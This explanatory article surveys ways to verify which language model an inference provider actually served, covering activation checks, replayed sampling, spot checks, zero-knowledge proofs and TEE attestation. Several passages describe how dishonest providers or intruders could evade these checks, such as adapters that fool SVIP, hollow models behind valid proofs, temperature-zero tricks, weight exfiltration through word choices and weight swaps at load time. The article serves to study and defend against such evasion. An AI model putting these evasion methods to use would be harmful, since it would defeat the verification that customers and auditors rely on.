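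*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC while training a reasoning model on text generated by computers that the project didn't control. Validators checked the records up to 100 times faster than the computers had produced the text. They checked the sampling separately, since it can't be verified from the activations.

### SVIP: a check without the large model

A user who can't run a 70-billion-parameter model can't replay its answers to check them. In *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), a trusted platform prepares a check that runs on an ordinary computer. The platform trains a small network to turn the claimed model's activations into a particular label for each prompt. Activations from other models should produce the wrong label.

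The label also depends on a secret that the platform gives to the user. The provider gets only an encoded form of this secret. It runs the claimed model on the prompt, feeds the activations and the encoded secret into the small network, and returns the result, which is about 4 kilobytes per prompt. The user computes a predicted label from this result, computes the correct label from the prompt and the secret, and accepts if the two labels are close enough.

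In tests on five models with 13 to 70 billion weights, the check wrongly flagged 3.0% to 4.4% of honest responses. It accepted fewer than 3% of responses from six much smaller models. Sun and colleagues calculate that combining 30 prompts brings both error rates below one in 100,000, assuming that a dishonest provider substitutes the model every time. For Llama-3.1-70B, an honest provider should pass about 97% of checks, and one that diverts a tenth of requests to Llama-2-7B should pass about 87%. Over 30 prompts, that is about 29 passes against 26, a difference too small for a user to detect reliably.

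Without the secret, a provider that ran no language model could compute a passing result 99.9% of the time. Even with the secret, a provider can train an *adapter* that makes a small model's activations look like the large model's. With Llama-2-13B as the claimed model, such attacks succeeded less than 50% of the time for up to 400 prompts under one secret, so the platform has to change secrets regularly. It should also retrain the whole system after about 200,000 secrets, because a provider posing as many users could start to work out how the secrets are encoded.

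Another problem is that SVIP takes its activations from the prompt, not the answer. Under the protocol as described, a provider could run the prompt through the genuine model and generate the reply with a cheaper one. SVIP is therefore better evidence that the provider is running the claimed model than that this model generated the text.

### DiFR: replaying the random choices

*DiFR* makes the provider's random choices repeatable to help determine who wrote the text. Its main method, Token-DiFR, needs only the answer from the provider, as long as both sides use the same seed and sampling procedure.

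Many inference servers pick a token by adding random noise to each token's raw score and taking the highest total. If $\ell_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, $g_i$ the noise generated from the seed and $T$ the temperature, the total is

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

The verifier computes the same totals and picks the token with the highest one, $\hat t$. If the provider returned the token $t^*$, the score for that position is $z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}$, which is zero when the two tokens match.

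For example, raw scores of 2.55 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney" correspond to the probabilities of 0.90 and 0.07 used earlier. At a temperature of 1, suppose the seed adds noise of 0.30 to "Canberra" and 1.10 to "Sydney". The totals are 2.85 and 1.10, so the genuine model answers "Canberra", and a provider that returns "Sydney" scores 1.75. If the noise is 0.10 and 2.70 instead, the totals are 2.65 and 2.70. "Sydney" now has the higher total, but an honest provider might return "Canberra" because of rounding, and would score only 0.05. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the average with those of servers known to be honest.

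A provider running a cheaper model can't blame an unlikely token on chance, because the seed determines the random choices in advance. In the experiments, honest servers and the verifier chose the same token over 98% of the time. Lowering the temperature defeated the check on average log probabilities but not Token-DiFR.

A companion method, Activation-DiFR, needs fewer tokens but more cooperation. The provider multiplies the activations $a$ by a random matrix $P$ that the verifier also knows, which condenses thousands of numbers into a handful, and hands over the result. The verifier does the same with its own activations $\hat a$ and measures the distance

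$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert.$$

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so the short lists differ noticeably only if the full ones do.

The researchers measured detection by *AUC*, the chance that a batch of tokens from a faulty server gets a worse score than a batch from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table lists the smallest batch they tried that reached an AUC of 0.99 with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models.

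| What the provider changed | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 300 tokens | 1 token |
| 8-bit storage of the model's working memory | 3,000 tokens | 8 tokens |
| A different seed | 100 tokens | Not reached with 16 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not reached with 10,000 | Not reached with 16 |

Token-DiFR needs so many tokens because a slightly altered model usually picks the same token as the original. When the altered model writes the same text as the genuine one would have, the user loses nothing on that answer. Activation-DiFR detects the alteration even when the text is identical, but it can't check the sampling, so it shares TOPLOC's loophole. It needs less data than TOPLOC. With different GPUs on the two sides, it used 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999 on the 8-bit memory, compared with TOPLOC's 32.

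Very few customers can choose the seed and also know the provider's sampling code. At temperature zero they need neither, so anyone with the weights can audit an open model today. In November 2025 the researchers sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's looked like the 8-bit version it advertises. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more.

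Much of the difference for Cerebras and DeepInfra probably came from an older prompt format with an older system prompt, so a verifier who doesn't know the exact prompt can mistake different instructions for a different model. A dishonest provider could also evade the temperature-zero audit by running the genuine model for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

Providers often speed up their service with *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or corrects them. *DiFR* outlines how to replay this process, but the provider would have to record how it arrived at each token, and the researchers haven't tested it.

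### Checking a random share of answers

Nobody needs to replay every answer. If a verifier checks each answer with probability $q$, and $m$ answers are false, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^m.$$

| Share checked | 10 false answers | 100 false answers | 1,000 false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

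At a given checking rate, the chance of catching a provider that cheats depends on the number of false answers, not on their share of the traffic. A provider that cheats on 1% of a million answers produces 10,000 false ones, and a verifier who checks one answer in a thousand will almost certainly catch some of them. But if there is only one false answer, such as an altered command sent to one developer, a verifier who checks 1% of answers will miss it 99% of the time. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a provider that cheats to save money but are unlikely to stop a targeted attack.

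The figures also assume that the check never misses a false answer. If it recognizes a false answer only half the time, $q$ becomes $q/2$, and the chance of catching at least one of 100 false answers at a 1% checking rate drops from 63% to 39%. False alarms also add up over many checks, as they do with statistical tests, so one failed check shouldn't be enough to conclude that a provider is cheating.

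The provider must hand over its records before it learns which answers the verifier will check. *INTELLECT-2* relies on this to deter cheating, rewarding contributors for valid work and penalizing them when a check fails. If the verifier checks a fraction $q$ of answers, cheating on an answer saves $s$, and getting caught costs $L$, then cheating pays on average only when $s > qL$. With 1% of answers checked, the penalty has to be at least 100 times the saving.

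### Letting providers check each other

A client who can't rerun the model can pay several providers to do it. In *refereed delegation*, which the Verde system applies to machine learning, the client gives the same job to at least two providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee compares digests of their intermediate results, repeatedly halving the range of steps until it finds the first one where they differ. This takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. The referee recomputes that step to see which provider got it wrong.

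The client needs at least one honest provider among those it hired and an honest referee, who does very little work. Rounding differences between honest providers would set off disputes, so Verde fixes the order of the arithmetic to make their results identical bit for bit.

*Proof-of-sampling* schemes save money by having other providers recompute only a random selection of answers, and they pay providers for agreeing and penalize them for deviating. No particular provider has to be inherently honest, but someone has to select the answers fairly and enforce the penalties. Sun and colleagues object that these protocols assume providers act rationally, never make mistakes and don't collude. The last assumption is the most doubtful, since one company can operate several supposedly independent providers and have them all return the same false answer.

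### Who can rerun the model

Replay is practical for anyone who has open weights and enough hardware to run them, such as a company that rents servers for a Llama model and wants to check its supplier. A provider can also use it to audit its own machines or its contractors. *DiFR* simulated a software fault in which 1% of tokens ignored the model's probabilities. Token-DiFR easily detected the fault in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score did not reveal a mild version of the fault, but the most extreme scores revealed it within 10,000 tokens. Checks like this might have shortened Anthropic's search for the faults of August 2025.

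Rinberg and colleagues propose using the same kind of audit to guard against theft. An intruder who controls a server could smuggle out the model's weights by encoding them in the word choices of ordinary answers. Replaying the answers on a separate, well-protected machine would limit how much could be hidden this way. They estimate that, for a one-terabyte model, this would increase the time needed to steal the weights unnoticed from about a day to more than 200 days.

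A closed model's provider could also give an outside auditor access. The auditor wouldn't necessarily need to hold the weights, because the reference run could take place inside a trusted execution environment. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses one to compute a full-precision reference and measures how much the deployed model's raw scores differ from it. Its tests treat 16-bit service as honest and 8-bit service as cheating, a distinction the auditor and provider would have to agree on beforehand.

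Ordinary customers of a closed model can't check an answer by running the model again. They don't have the weights, usually don't know the full system prompt, and can't compute the activations needed to check a provider's record. They have to rely on an auditor's report, or on a provider that can prove what it ran without revealing the weights.

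## Can a provider prove what it ran without revealing the model?

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could let customers of a closed model check that one fixed set of weights produced an answer, without seeing the weights.

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual procedure. The provider publishes the model's architecture $A$ (the number, size and arrangement of its layers) and a commitment to the weights, $\mathrm{Com}(W)$. For a prompt $x$, it returns an answer $y$ and a proof $\pi$. The client then runs

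$$\mathrm{Verify}(A, x, y, \mathrm{Com}(W), \pi),$$

which should accept only if the committed weights, in the declared architecture, turn $x$ into $y$.

If a router changes the prompt or the answer, the proof no longer matches and the client rejects it. With TOPLOC, a provider could generate the answer with a small model, then run the large model on it to produce the activation records. A proof that covers the choice of every token prevents this when the temperature is zero or the seed is fixed, because the committed model can then give only one answer.

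### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and there is a quick way to check such a product. Suppose $X$ holds a model's internal numbers for two tokens and $W$ holds some weights:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y = XW = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

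The verifier picks a random vector $r$, say $(2, 3)$, and tests whether $X(Wr) = Yr$. Here $Wr = (28, 38)$, so $X(Wr) = (104, 236)$, and $Yr$ is the same. If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, $Yr$ would be $(104, 239)$ and the test would fail.

A wrong $Y$ passes only if the random numbers happen to cancel the error. In arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, this happens with probability at most $1/p$. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million.

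The verifier needs $W$ to compute $Wr$, so this check isn't zero-knowledge. In a proof system, the provider computes such values itself and uses the commitment to show that they come from the committed weights. Each value still gives the verifier one equation that the weights satisfy, and enough equations would determine the weights. Zero-knowledge systems therefore mask these values with fresh random numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system without this masking and warns that it would leak closed weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits only open models.

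The provider must not know $r$ before it has fixed $Y$. To avoid back-and-forth messages, the provider and verifier each compute $r$ by hashing everything the provider has committed to so far. The provider can't choose $r$ directly, but it can change some detail of its commitments and hash again, hoping for an $r$ that lets a false $Y$ pass. Proof systems must remain secure against a huge number of such attempts.

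### Why softmax and rounding are costly

Proof systems of this kind work with whole numbers modulo a prime, which they can add and multiply cheaply. A language model needs other operations too. One is softmax, which turns a list of scores $z$ into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The model uses the exponential in every attention layer to calculate how much each earlier token affects the current one. The exponential doesn't reduce to a few additions and multiplications, so the provider looks up its value in a public table and proves that each pair of input and output appears there. Solberg's table has 67 million rows. Running 16,384 tokens through a Qwen model with 32 billion weights takes about 700 billion lookups.

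Rounding is a problem because a processor does it almost for free, while the proof has to justify every instance. To show that 1,003 divided by 16 rounds to $c = 63$, the provider proves that

$$0 \le 1003 + 8 - 16c < 16.$$

The middle expression is 3 for $c = 63$, 19 for 62 and −13 for 64, so only 63 passes. But numbers modulo a prime have no natural order, and −13 is the same number as $p - 13$. The provider therefore needs another table lookup to show that the result lies between 0 and 15.

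Floating-point numbers make proving much slower, because each addition has to align two numbers of different scale and then round the sum. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) finds that simulating this arithmetic could make proving more than 1,200 times slower. Practical systems convert the model to whole numbers instead.

They also have to keep every sum below the prime. For example, 9 + 5 equals 1 modulo 13, so a provider could report a total of 14 as 1. Solberg's prime is about $2^{31}$, and the largest sum in an ordinary layer is below $2^{29}$.

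The conversion produces a slightly different model. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. Benchmark scores changed less. Two converted Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general-knowledge and mathematics questions.

Even so, an ordinary server's answers will rarely match the whole-number model's exactly. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that, for Anthropic's FlashProve system, none of 192 replies from conventional floating-point software matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. Solberg cites a disagreement rate of 6.8% per token on one set of texts, and at that rate only about one in 1,100 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout. A provider that wants to prove its answers exactly must therefore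 serve the whole-number model to its customers.

### From GPT-2 to a model with 400 billion weights

In 2024, zkLLM could prove an inference by a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, producing a proof of about 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presented a faster design in 2025. According to Gong and colleagues, this design proves an inference by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 25 seconds.

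Other designs made the proofs smaller but still had trouble with large models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) adapts DeepSeek's model and keeps the proof at a constant size by proving that earlier proofs are valid. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model one layer at a time. Its proof for one part of a layer is 2,016 bytes, but its attention proof needed over 128 gigabytes of memory once the layer was 512 numbers wide, which is narrower than GPT-2's layers, at 768.

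Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and released it on 2 November 2026. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. It uses about 17 billion per token, and the prover works only on those.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics card, or a 1,024-token request in about nine seconds. The proof is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor needs 17 to 21 seconds to check it. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Anthropic figures quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*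 (2026). FlashProve would be over 5,000 times faster, but this is Anthropic's comparison of its own system with a rival.

| System | Model | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes per inference | Yes |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | About 25 seconds per inference | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 4-bit | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | Yes |
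| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | No |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the hardware and the amount of text differ. The start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model. It hasn't published its code, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

### What a proof costs and covers

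Proving still takes far more computing than running the model. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per graphics card at 71 to 93 times the *prefill* time of a fast deployment on eight H100s. Prefill is the stage in which the model reads a prompt, before it writes anything. Since writing a token takes perhaps 3 to 10 times as much computing as reading one, the overhead for a long answer might be closer to 7 to 30 times.

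Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request with Sable costs 6.4 cents, or about \$16 per million tokens. That is more than the \$11.25 that OpenAI charged for a million input and a million output tokens of GPT-5. Hardware attestation is much cheaper, but the user must trust the chip's manufacturer.

A provider could save money by proving only the answers that a customer or auditor selects afterwards. FlashProve's overhead is typically 72 times, so proving 1% of requests would add 72% to the computing needed for prefill, and proving 0.1% would add about 7%. This would have the same chance of catching a false answer as random checks by replay.

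By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one that follows a window of up to 1,024 tokens. That is enough for a multiple-choice answer, but it leaves the rest of a longer reply unchecked. An optional mode checks every token, and Ticong reports that this made no measurable difference to speed. But it accepts tokens other than the model's most probable one, within limits that the customer would need to examine.

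Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and accepts a truncated reply as a complete one. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the stopping rule, and sampling from a seed the provider didn't choose. But the proof for a 4,096-token sequence is about 135 megabytes, and it doesn't hide the weights.

FlashProve hides the weights, but only for a limited number of proofs from each commitment. The provider encodes the weights with extra data before committing, and every proof reveals a few positions of the encoded version. After enough proofs, someone could reconstruct the weights from those positions. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches. With 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new commitment, which takes another 39 minutes.

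The model's architecture is also public, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to produce a proof could reveal something about the weights. The team has proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but Help Net Security notes that this doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run all match.

### FlashProve-Next: sampling the real computation

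FlashProve-Next, by independent researcher Liang Song, tries to avoid both the whole-number model and the computation needed to prove every step. The provider commits to the weights in the format it actually uses, along with its hidden system prompt and sampling rule. Its server then runs normally while added software records the numbers that pass between blocks of the computation.

Once the answer is finished, the provider commits to this record. A hash of the commitments determines which blocks the provider must prove, and blocks that take more computation are more likely to be selected. For each selected block, the proof recomputes the output from the recorded input and checks that the recorded output is within the range that normal rounding allows. Because every check starts from the provider's recorded numbers, small differences don't build up from block to block. In tests on five models,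 the check wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication and related work.

Suppose half the work, measured by cost, is bad. A random sample then misses the bad part with probability $1/2$, and 105 independent samples all miss it with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{105} = 2^{-105}.$$

The provider could change its commitments slightly and try again until the hash selects only good blocks. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts, about 18 billion billion. The chance that any of them succeeds is at most

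$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41},$$

or about one in two trillion.

The full proof uses 105 samples from each of three pools: processing the input, generating the answer and choosing the tokens. With a single pool, a provider could too easily cheat on the answer. For a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, generation is only about 5% of the total computation, so most samples would come from other steps even if a cheaper model wrote the whole reply.

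Lower thresholds need more samples for the same level of security:

| Share of bad work that the proof rules out | Samples per pool | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more (default) | 105 | 1 |
| 30% or more | 205 | 1.95 times |
| 20% or more | 327 | 3.1 times |
| 10% or more | 691 | 6.6 times |

Song acknowledges that, at the default setting, a provider can skip just under half the work in a pool, or replace just under half the generated tokens, without violating the statement the proof establishes. In practice, the sampling is stricter than this. If 49% of one pool were bad, all 105 samples would miss the bad part only about once in $2^{102}$ attempts. But if 10% were bad, they would miss it about once in 64,000 attempts, and a provider that kept retrying could soon get a valid proof.

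Song expects ordinary cheating to exceed the threshold. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes essentially all the work bad, and quantizing all the matrices made 68% of it bad in a test, even before a stricter way of counting was applied. But changing one command in a long answer leaves the amount of bad work far below the threshold, and Song explicitly excludes such tampering from the guarantee.

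A provider could also save a lot of work with a cheat designed to get around the checks. Song estimates that one such method would avoid about 70% of the work of processing a prompt, with only about 4% of the computing counted as bad. Nobody has measured its effect on the answers. With long prompts, a provider could ignore earlier tokens that barely affect the result. In an idealized test on a small Qwen model with prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, this produced no differences larger than those from rounding. It saved 19% to 55% of the computing, depending on how much the provider had to record.

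The system is far less mature than FlashProve. It is described in a preprint by one author, and most of the complete proofs are for small models. Proving a response from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of computing on a graphics card, even in a lighter mode with 153 samples in total. A test on a 30-billion-weight model used public weights. Song also says that part of the zero-knowledge argument for the newest prover is unfinished.

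### A large model that does little work

Even a perfect proof doesn't show how much work went into an answer. For example, a proof that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 doesn't show that anyone did 99 additions, because $100 \times 101 / 2$ gives the same result.

Gong and colleagues show that a provider can serve customers with a much smaller model than it declares and still prove its answers. The provider declares a large architecture but chooses secret weights that make the large model give exactly the same answers as the small one. If someone asks for a proof, the provider can produce a genuine one for the large architecture, because the committed weights do give that answer. They call this a "Hollow-LLM" and call the difference between the declared work and the necessary work the *effort gap*.

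The proof is valid, and the provider hasn't changed its weights since committing to them, but the customer has inferred too much from the declared size. Gong and colleagues found the same mistake in public explanations of the technology. For example, a glossary from Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency storage devices, describes a certificate with "details such as model size and parameters" that confirms a computation took place.

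The attack saves the most when proofs are rare, because the provider serves every request at the small model's cost and pays for a proof of the large architecture only when someone asks for one. If every answer needed a proof, proving would cost far more than the provider saves on serving. A provider might still use the attack to make its model look larger, because many prices and some rules depend on the declared number of weights, as Gong and colleagues note.

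This problem doesn't affect models with public weights. At least in a system like Sable, where the commitment is an ordinary digest, anyone can compute it from the published files and compare it with the provider's. If a provider claims to run Llama 4 Maverick but commits to a hollow imitation, the two values will differ. For the same reason, Gong and colleagues exclude commitments tied to a known reference model.

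The provider of a closed model could let an independent auditor inspect the weights in confidence and confirm which commitment matches them. Gong and colleagues also suggest testing the model's behaviour, comparing it with reference models or measuring how much computing the servers do. They expect such audits to catch some exaggerated claims but didn't test any of these methods. Response time alone is weak evidence, because a provider can deliberately delay a small model's responses.

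### The committed model and the advertised one

A commitment is a number, so customers can't tell which model it stands for until someone links it to one they know. Ticong stresses that customers must get the commitment from a trusted party other than the service they are checking. Otherwise, a router could commit to a cheap model, label it as an expensive one, and still give a valid proof for every answer.

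Anthropic suggests that independent evaluators could use such proofs to confirm that the public is getting the model they tested. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), the company also sees a use in checking whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development. Each use needs something in addition to the proof:

| What someone wants to know | What they need besides valid proofs |
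|---|---|
| Did the same weights answer in March and June? | The same commitment in both months |
| Are these the weights that an evaluator tested? | The evaluator's own record of the commitment |
| Is this really Llama 4 Maverick? | The published weights, or someone trusted who has compared them |
| Has the hidden system prompt stayed the same? | A commitment that also covers the prompt, as in FlashProve-Next |
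| Does the model do as much work as its size suggests? | A confidential inspection of the weights |
| Is the model as good as advertised? | Test results for the same commitment |

For the last row, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving the test results themselves. The provider runs the committed model on a set of questions, proves that each answer came from that model, and combines the proofs into a certificate. Customers can then check that later answers come from the same weights. A hollow model would get the small model's score, whatever its declared size.

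FlashProve seems to make such a certificate practical. At nine seconds per question, one H100 could prove the answers to all 1,273 questions of MedQA, the medical exam from the CISPA audit, in a little over three hours. This assumes that every question fits within 1,024 tokens and that the model answers without reasoning first. The provider would also have to commit to the weights before seeing the questions. Otherwise, it could train the model on them and prove an inflated score.

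## What does hardware attestation prove about a served model?

Producing a zero-knowledge proof takes far more computing than producing the answer it covers. Hardware attestation usually adds a few percent of overhead, but customers have to trust the companies that make the processors.

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates a program from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has, and detects attempts to change that memory (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

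Older TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program, which developers often had to adapt. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so ordinary inference software can run inside it unchanged. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* lists Google Cloud, Azure and Tencent among the companies that rent out such machines. Nvidia's H100 and its successors extend the protection to the GPU.

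### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a customer's program, the client, wants to use an open model on a rented server with a TDX processor and an Nvidia GPU.

1. **The client sends a nonce**, a fresh random number, and the server's signed report has to include it. Otherwise, the operator could save a report from the approved software, start different software and keep sending the old report.
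2. **The processor measures the software.** When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a digest of its initial memory, called the *measurement*. If the operator has modified the software, the measurement changes. The virtual machine can also log each file $f$ that it opens later and add the file's digest to a protected register, $r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}}, H(f))$. Software can add to this register but can't rewrite it, so a malicious program can't erase its own entry.
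3. **The processor and the GPU sign reports** with keys built into the hardware. An operator without such hardware can't make up a report. The GPU's report also shows that it is running in its protected mode, so the operator can't quietly connect an ordinary card and read or change the data on it.
4. **The client checks the certificates and the measurement.** The certificates link the signing keys to Intel and Nvidia, and lists of revoked versions reveal hardware with known security holes. The client then compares the measurement with the one it expects, because genuine hardware will also sign a report about malicious software.
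5. **The client checks the connection key.** The server creates a key pair inside the TEE and includes a digest of the public key in the report. The client encrypts its request to that key only. Without this step, an operator could forward a genuine report from one machine and answer from another.

In simplified form, the processor's report is

$$R = \mathrm{Sign}_{hw}\big(m,\; H(pk, n)\big),$$

where $hw$ is the hardware's signing key, $m$ the measurement, $pk$ the public key for the connection and $n$ the nonce.

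Hardware attestation is stronger evidence than a provider's ordinary signature, because a provider can sign any model name it likes. With attestation, the private key for the connection stays inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), where only the measured software can use it. However, an operator who extracted the hardware's own signing key could forge the whole attestation report.

The client also needs a trustworthy source for the expected measurement. If the software is open source and always compiles to the same file, the client can build it and compute the measurement itself. If the developer publishes only the finished program, the client can compute its digest. But if the software is secret, the client has to trust the developer to provide the right value. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that the client then learns only that "something with this digest is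 running inside the TEE".

### The weights need their own digest

Even a correct measurement of open-source software doesn't identify the model. A server usually reads the weights from a disk after the virtual machine has started, so the measurement taken at launch doesn't cover them. The same approved program could load a Llama model with 70 billion weights or one with 8 billion, and its launch measurement would be identical.

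*Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests attested AI services every day, records one case of model substitution. On 5 May 2026, a client program called hermes-agent requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service NEAR AI, which silently substituted Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The service may just have been redirecting requests for a retired model. The client caught the substitution by comparing the reported model name with the requested one, which worked only because the service reported the substitute's real name.

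For closed weights behind an open-source server, Imamura describes a check that doesn't depend on names. The server computes a digest of the weights $W$ that it has loaded and includes it in the signed evidence, for example as

$$R = \mathrm{Sign}_{hw}\big(m,\; H(pk, n, H(W))\big).$$

The client uses $m$ to confirm that the server runs the approved code. That code computes the digest correctly, so the client can then rely on $H(W)$. An operator who altered the code to report a false digest would change $m$.

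The server must hash the same copy of the weights that it uses. If it hashed a file on the operator's disk and then read the file again to load the model, the operator could replace the file in between. An attack during loading is realistic. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, mentions the company's own Sleepy Pickles attack, which swaps a model's weights as the server loads them.

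The client also has to know which digest to expect. For an open model, it can compute the digest from the published files or take it from the publisher's signed list. A quantized copy has a different digest, so the client needs to know which version the provider promised. For a closed model, someone has to link the digest to a model that has been tested.

Even with the right weights, the measured program might add a hidden system prompt or send some requests to another server. Someone therefore has to read the code and check which settings the operator can still change. According to the registry, such an audit of the service Tinfoil found that none of the operator-controlled settings could affect the prompt.

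An attested program may not run a model at all. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a product page from the reseller Phala, lists Anthropic's model with a TDX attestation and names Phala as the provider. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so the attestation presumably covers only a gateway that forwards requests. It could show that Phala left the answer unchanged, but not which model Anthropic ran.

### A certificate for hidden weights

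A customer can use a digest of secret weights to confirm only that the same weights are still in use. Imamura proposes linking that digest to a test result without showing the customer the weights.

Suppose a provider wants to show that its closed model resists prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains hidden instructions. The provider loads the weights into a second TEE, which runs a public auditing program. The program computes $H(W)$, puts the model through a public set of tests and records a score, say 940 attacks resisted out of 1,000. The hardware then signs a certificate:

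$$A = \mathrm{Sign}_{hw}\big(m_{\text{audit}},\; H(H(W),\, \text{tests},\, \text{score})\big).$$

When a customer connects to the provider's normal server, the client checks that server's report and the certificate. The client computes $m_{\text{audit}}$ from the public auditing program, so the provider can't substitute a rigged test. If the report and the certificate contain the same $H(W)$, the model loaded on the server is the one that scored 940. The comparison would fail if the provider had attached a good model's certificate to a cheaper model.

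If the server's code is also secret, the provider compiles it inside another TEE, which certifies that source code with a certain digest produced a program with a certain measurement. An audit certificate for the same source code can then record, for example, that a security scanner found no problems. The client uses the source code's digest to link the two certificates, without seeing the code.

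A provider can still audit many versions of a model, or repeat a test that has random elements, and publish only the best score. If an inferior model had a 5% chance of passing such a test by luck, 20 attempts would give it a 64% chance of passing at least once. Imamura therefore advises customers to specify the tests they require instead of accepting whatever certificates the provider offers. The provider can also reuse a certificate until the chip maker revokes the TEE version that produced it. The provider must then run the audit again.

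The proposal is far from a working service for language models. Imamura's prototype runs a security scanner on Python code inside SGX and produces a signed result. The version for hidden weights is a design sketch, and it needs a TEE with a protected GPU. Imamura also wants a neutral party, such as a cloud company, to host the auditor, because a provider with physical access to the machine might be able to forge certificates.

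### What protection costs

The slowdown depends on the hardware, the model and the software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compared Intel's processors with Nvidia's H100 GPU, mainly using Llama 2 models. Asad and Grunseid later measured Nvidia's newer B200 by running the same workload on the same machine with protection on and off.

| Hardware | Model and workload | Overhead |
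|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, one processor | Llama2-7B, 1,024 tokens in, 128 out | 4.8–6.2% |
| Intel TDX, one processor | The same | 5.5–10.7% |
| One H100 | Llama2-7B, various input and batch sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | Under 1% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights, mostly writing | About 1.5% |
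| Eight B200s | The same | About 3% |

The B200 GPU computes about as fast with protection on as with it off. Protection adds delay mainly in communication, because every instruction from the processor to the GPU travels over an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test with Qwen3.5-9B, the server sent about 185 instructions per step, which added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step and cut the server's output by a third. Bundling the instructions and patching the software removes most of this delay.

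Encrypting the traffic between GPUs reduces the bandwidth between them by about 10 to 18%. The effect on the service is smaller because the GPUs spend only part of their time exchanging data. On eight B200s, the overhead for MiniMax-M2.7 was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens but only a few percent for answers of 2,048 tokens, because most of the exchange happens while the model processes the prompt.

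Starting a protected server also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without. At those speeds, loading 140 gigabytes of weights would take 40 seconds instead of three. They didn't measure attestation. The registry's probes of four working NEAR AI models took two to six seconds each, but its probes of two models on another platform took 37 and 66 seconds. A client that attests once per connection would spread this time over many requests.

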